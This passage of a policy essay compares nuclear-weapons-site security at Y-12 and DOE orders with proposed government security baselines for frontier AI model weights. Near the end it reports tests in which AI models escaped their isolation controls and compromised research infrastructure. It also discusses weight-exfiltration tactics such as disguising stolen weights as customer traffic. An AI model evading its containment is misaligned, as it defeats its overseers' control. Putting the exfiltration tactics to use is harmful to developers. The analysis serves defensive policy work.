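Y-12's record on repairs looks less reassuring. In 2025 the site had 65 compensatory measures for fire protection, only 12 fewer than the year before, and NNSA was "very concerned". The backlog of repairs to fire protection systems stood at 6.8 months, against a goal of three months at most. The evaluation gives no figures for cameras or fence alarms, but the fire protection figures suggest that Y-12 still relies on substitutes for working equipment longer than it should.

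NNSA found that the contractor assurance system had become better at spotting problems early, but its main weakness was that corrective actions often did not work. The site had much the same problem in 2012, but NNSA now criticises it openly.

The fee gives the contractor little direct reason to put security first. Security shared $12.1 million with six other subjects, including finance and legal work. If all seven counted equally, security was worth about $1.7 million, or roughly 2 percent of the $76.5 million available for running the site. NNSA can still deduct more after a serious failure, as it did in 2012.

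### The August 2026 order

On August 5, 2026, DOE replaced eight security orders with one, Order 470.7. As recently as 2023, it was planning to split its main security order in two. The new order is meant to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with an approach that puts money and people where the risk is greatest. In its announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), DOE cites more than three decades of outside advice that its rules were too complex and promises to preserve strong oversight.

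Much of this repeats the case for the reforms of 2009 to 2012. Contractors now develop their own local plans for locks, barriers, vaults and entry searches, and for testing and maintaining alarms and cameras. Unlike the 1995 order, the new order requires no yearly performance test and leaves guard testing to each site's security plan. It also sets no deadline for repairing a broken camera.

The new order has safeguards that the earlier reform lacked. A federal official must approve the plan, which then has the force of a DOE order, so DOE can fine a contractor that breaks certain parts of it. A contractor could not properly approve easier sensor tests for itself, as Y-12's contractor apparently did in March 2012.

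Under the order, NNSA's sites must start from the design basis threat, while DOE's other offices are to develop their own assumptions about attackers' numbers, equipment and tactics, and their own thresholds for accepting risk. The Department of Energy (2025) had issued a similar order for its Office of Nuclear Energy a year earlier, with some nearly identical wording.

That office is responsible for Idaho National Laboratory, one of the six long-term Category I sites in 2008. If the laboratory still has Category I material, it could now prepare for a different number of attackers than an NNSA site with the same material. After the 2012 intrusion, C. Donald Alston objected to this kind of difference.

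DOE can put the new rules into contracts quickly. It added the new order to the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, on August 18 and removed several of the old orders the same day. The contract still lists the design basis threat order, even though the laboratory is outside NNSA.

Security at the weapons sites now depends heavily on the federal officials who approve the plans. They need enough expertise to notice when a contractor has proposed too few patrols or too little testing, and enough independence from the site to refuse. Sandra Finan's task force doubted that field office staff had that independence. In 2015, NNSA agreed to study how many overseers it needed. *GAO Urges NNSA to Assess Workforce Needs, Update ST&E Facility Investment Plans* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO was still urging NNSA in July 2026 to analyse its workforce needs fully.

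## 2024 to 2026: government security baselines for AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, mostly write their own security standards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' published policies by the evaluation group METR, lists the protection of model weights among the elements they share. Anyone who copies the weights, which are a trained model's numerical parameters, can run the model. A developer can usually weaken its own policy without anyone else's approval, whereas a DOE contractor needs a federal official to accept a security risk. Since 2024, several proposals would have the government set the baseline, and some of them borrow openly from DOE.

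### What a thief would gain

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of data and computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied a model's weights could avoid that cost and run the model for less than half a cent for roughly every 750 words. The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and its restrictions on dangerous uses.

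Theft of model weights is harder to detect and reverse than theft of uranium. Missing uranium should show up in the inventory, and guards can chase the thief and take it back. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the thief can quickly make more copies. DOE's strategy of containment with recapture therefore has no real equivalent for weights, and defenders have to stop the copy before it leaves. RAND reported that at least one leading model had already leaked irreversibly by 2024, and thought a second case might also count.

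The size of a frontier model's weights makes them easier to defend. An engineer can memorize a model's design, but the weights fill terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Most employees need to use the model but not to read the file, so a developer can keep the weights behind an interface that only passes questions in and answers out. The developer can also cap how much data leaves.

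| Limit on outgoing data (invented) | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |

These delays help only if somebody notices the theft in progress, and at Y-12 nobody used the delay the fences provided. A low limit can also slow the service for customers. If 100,000 people use the model at once and each receives 200 bytes of text a second, the service needs 20 megabytes a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as customer traffic and send them at a tenth of that rate would finish in about 12 days.

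That trade-off may be why the experts RAND consulted argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. A strict limit probably makes the most sense for an unreleased model that only a few employees use.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, numbered OC1 to OC5. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, so a system at SL3 should probably stop attackers up to OC3. A protective measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it blocks.

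| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
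| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with physical access, eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

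Like DOE's design basis threat, RAND's scale starts from the attackers. But RAND published its scale and left governments and companies to decide which level a given model needs. Separating the scale from that decision would have addressed James Noel's 2004 complaint that DOE was mixing the threat with the budget. A government that could afford only SL3 could say so openly, without claiming that state hackers had become less capable.

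A company can implement every measure on a level's long list and still not be secure, just as Y-12 had cameras but was still breached in 2012. RAND warned that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. From SL4 upwards, the benchmarks include deliberate attempts to extract the model weights, which is about as close as a computer system comes to a force-on-force test.

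### Four ways to impose a baseline

A year later, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) took up enforcement in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They studied seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that a regime needs a capable institution to run it, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. They then set out four approaches for AI.

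| Approach | Who would check | What a failing company could lose | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Money, permission to operate, its reputation | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Outside assessors, under a federal purchasing programme | Federal business | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors, under an industry body | Its certificate and its reputation | Medium-low |
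| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Nothing | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, a developer would register its model and assess the risks itself. The regulator would assign the model to a tier, and the developer would submit a security plan for approval and inspection. Audits and quarterly risk reports would follow. This process resembles DOE's oversight of its sites. The regulator would also run its own penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in, and take reports from whistleblowers. Both would have been useful at Y-12, where headquarters received little information beyond the contractors' own reports.

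Mitch and colleagues rate compliance under this approach as highly likely, since a law would cover every developer of high-risk models. That looks optimistic, given that DOE had strong powers over its contractors and most of its sites had still not met the 2005 standard when it dropped the standard in 2008.

Purchasing rules are gentler because a company that dislikes them can give up federal customers, but that also limits how strict the rules can be. Industry certification is even more limited in this way, although companies may take rules more seriously when they have helped write them. Voluntary cooperation could still help in particular areas. For instance, the government could share intelligence about attackers or help vet employees.

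The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a more ambitious plan by people who had worked on RAND's levels. They propose a two-to-three-year national programme to develop the tools for SL5, whether or not anyone uses them immediately. The programme would start with small prototype data centres that run finished models rather than train new ones. Full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. The government would own and run them through partnerships "similar to DOE national laboratories", and government hackers would test important AI systems every quarter.

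### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public cannot tell whether or how far it deals with stolen weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence."

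The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare described the overall arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

On September 29 several technology companies also signed a White House accord promising strong internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding". In a hostile opinion piece, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) complains that the accord has no effective enforcement. That criticism is fair, because a moral obligation does not give inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

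Congress was considering firmer measures. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks were the most likely route to a law that year, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators still disagreed about how far to go.

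Unlike an adversary baseline, a duty of care does not specify which attackers a company must defend against. One company could decide that reasonable steps meant stopping criminals, another that they meant stopping foreign intelligence agencies, and a court might settle the question only after a theft. However, a duty of care would go out of date less easily than a list of measures.

In August, Representative Celeste Maloy proposed the ATOMIC Act, the subject of KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that there were dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation and executive action, set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive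 Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the role of federal testing. Bills that Congress does not pass before the new session in January 2027 will lapse.

An Illinois AI law is due to take effect that same month, and a federal law could displace it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must override state laws because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups instead asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could add to. There is a good case for a single standard for protecting model weights, since copies of the same model may be stored in several states. But if Congress overrides state laws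 before a federal standard is ready, there may be no binding standard.

Defence purchasing rules only partly address the security of model weights. The Defense Department has a certification scheme for its contractors' cybersecurity, and RAND's SL3 includes the scheme's top level. But the scheme is meant to protect the government's information, so it does not by itself require a company to protect its own weights. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, described by Defense One (2026), would require the Pentagon to get written senior approval for AI uses such as nuclear missions and lethal targeting. The bill would also hold frontier developers more accountable, but the approval rule covers the military's use of models and does not address theft.

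### The proposal modelled on DOE

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal from November, makes the most explicit use of DOE as a model. It names no author. It has three parts:

- **Hazard levels:** NIST, the federal standards agency, would work with DOE's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define levels of danger and the safeguards for each. They would publish the levels within six months.
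- **Resident examiners:** a team of federal examiners would work inside each leading developer, with full access to its facilities and models, and check that safeguards matched the risk.
- **Liability for defence AI:** companies that knowingly hid serious risks in military systems, or recklessly ignored warning signs, could face lawsuits and penalties.

The hazard levels draw on DOE's classification of nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. DOE's hazard categories are part of its safety rules and rank facilities by the harm an accident could do. They do not specify how many attackers a site must defeat. An AI hazard level would likewise establish how dangerous a model is without identifying who might try to steal it, so the proposal would also need something like RAND's attacker classes.

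Six months is also very little time. DOE took 21 months to replace its own standard after September 11, even though most of the people who had to agree worked for one department.

### DOE contractors and AI developers compared

Some of the comparisons below come from these proposals, and the rest are inferences from DOE's record.

| Question | DOE weapons sites | AI developers in late 2026 | Basis of the comparison |
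|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the asset? | The government | The company | IFP, which proposes government-owned data centres |
| Who pays for security? | The government | The company | Inference |
| Who may inspect? | Resident federal officials and independent DOE inspectors | Largely whomever the company agrees to admit | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which cites banks, nuclear power plants and weapons factories |
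| Is the baseline secret? | Yes | RAND's levels are public but optional; the federal framework is unpublished | Inference |
| What are the penalties? | Lower fees, fines, loss of the contract | Mainly lost business | Inference; Mitch and colleagues list penalties a regulator could add |
| Can the government replace the operator? | Yes, slowly | No | Inference |

Ownership is probably the most important difference between nuclear weapons sites and AI companies. DOE can write security requirements into a contract because the government owns the site and the uranium. The government generally needs a law to bind an AI company that does not want to do business with it. A closer precedent is the handful of private plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission made the government responsible for attacks too large for the plants' private guards.

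AI companies would raise the same issue at SL4 and SL5, where the attackers are foreign states. A law could set the company's duty at SL3 and make a federal agency responsible for the rest, or require SL5 and help pay for it. If it did neither, nobody would be responsible for stopping attacks beyond those the company had to stop.

DOE paid for its own standard, which gave it a reason to assume fewer attackers. Officials who set a standard for AI companies would be spending the companies' money, so they might instead ask for too much, and the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for less. IFP points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromises its model, and loses ground to competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. A common rule would remove that competitive disadvantage among American companies, but not between them and foreign ones.

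Resident examiners can be a weaker check than they seem. Y-12's resident federal officials believed they could not insist on repairs, and Sandra Finan thought such officials were too close to their sites. An examiner at an AI developer would need written authority to order repairs, and someone from outside would have to check the examiner's work periodically. Recruiting examiners could also be difficult, because the people best able to judge a frontier developer's security could earn far more by working for one.

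There is less reason to keep security requirements secret for AI developers than for DOE sites. Publishing the exact number of attackers a DOE site must be prepared to repel would help terrorists plan, but publishing that a model must meet SL4 tells a foreign intelligence agency little it could not guess. There is more reason to keep the details of a company's defences secret, and RAND's SL4 calls for protecting them. A government could publish the required level and the share of companies that passed, and keep the test results secret.

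An AI regulator might have more power than DOE to penalize companies. NNSA deducted $12.2 million from B&W's fee after the intrusion and found it hard to replace the company quickly. A regulator that could stop a developer from selling its newest model could threaten it with a much larger loss. But suspending sales would not protect the model, because its weights would still be on the same servers. Similarly, the uranium at Y-12 still needed guards while the site was shut down after the intrusion. A regulator would therefore also need the power to order the weights moved somewhere safer, or deleted, if a company could not secure them.

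Unlike nuclear material, an AI model can attack the systems that hold it, so the nuclear record offers no comparison for this risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A security baseline for AI should therefore count the model as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees. OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

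### How quickly an AI baseline can date

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. On December 1 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

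The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result still undermines a baseline that assumes skilled attacks need a large, expensive team, though it does not establish that the models could steal weights from a well-guarded developer.

RAND had cautioned that its estimates applied to a single operation and that many attempts would raise the odds of success. If each attack on a better-defended network had only a 1 percent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. At $168 each, they would cost only about $50,000. Real attempts are not independent, because an alert defender would learn from the early ones, but this again requires someone to check the alarms.

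About eight months separated the two results. DOE's 2003 standard gave sites roughly three years to comply after it was written, so an AI standard on that timetable could be several generations of models out of date before anyone met it. RAND's classes may stay useful longer than its lists of measures. The regulator can keep "stop a criminal syndicate" as the goal while raising its estimate of what a syndicate with the latest models can do. It could run tests like the institute's on each new model and revise the measures whenever a model's results crossed a set threshold.

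Frequent revision also causes problems, as DOE's contractors found when they delayed permanent construction. Software is easier to change than a guard tower or a data centre, so requirements for buildings and hardware should probably change much less often than those for software.

### Objections

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, rejects the case against nuclear-style security in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, after first setting it out. He accepts that strict measures slow research, because restricting access means fewer people can contribute and dividing up information means fewer can spot a mistake. No company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor when he wrote, so a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable. Researchers might also leave for a less annoying employer or another country.

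The objection is stronger because American AI companies depend on many people who are not US citizens. Requiring a security clearance for everyone would therefore not work, and it could destroy the lead that the security was supposed to protect.

Brundage replies that he would protect less, concentrating on the weights of the most important models and accepting that many research ideas will leak, because a person can take an idea to another company and explain it in a sentence or two. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, even among researchers. Colleagues could therefore keep discussing their methods and using the model, which answers much of the objection about open research.

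Restricting access to the weights also partly helps with foreign staff. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Vetting 30 people is manageable even if each check takes months. But the engineers who maintain the servers and write the restricted interface could also create a way around it, so the number who need vetting is probably higher. IFP proposes special screening for people with sensitive access, which need not be a full clearance or exclude every non-citizen.

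Another objection is that attackers may not need to steal the weights, because they can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation. Brundage doubts that this always produces as good a model, and expects attackers to want some original models anyway. That seems right for now, but if distillation improved enough, expensive protection for the weights would achieve much less.

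Brundage also argues that good security and usability can go together, because nobody has ever blown up New York or San Francisco with a stolen nuclear weapon, even though the weapons have to be ready for use. The point about readiness is stronger than the point about theft. Nobody stole uranium from Y-12 in 2012 either, although its guards could mistake hammering on the wall for maintenance. The clean record may partly be because few competent thieves have tried. AI companies can expect more attempts, and they may not notice the successful ones, since RAND found that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

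Some of the necessary technology was also unfinished. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it, but it was not ready for production in 2024. Brundage later wrote that it still did not scale to the largest models. He wants governments to pay for shared research so that companies do not each have to solve the same problems alone.

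The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for relying on evaluation methods, measurements and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and warns that building them will take years. DOE made the same mistake with its 2003 rule on chemicals. A regulator could avoid it by starting with SL1 and SL2, where the experts already agree and the tests are familiar, and adding higher levels as it learns to check them. But neither level protects against insiders or foreign intelligence agencies, so the most dangerous models would have to wait for adequate protection or stay out of use.

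A developer has no reason to guard its own copy of a model's weights once it has published them, and Brundage values the benefits of some open models. But a rule that required expensive security for secret weights and none for published ones would give companies an incentive to publish. If a model is dangerous enough to need SL4, the government also has to decide whether its owner may publish the weights.
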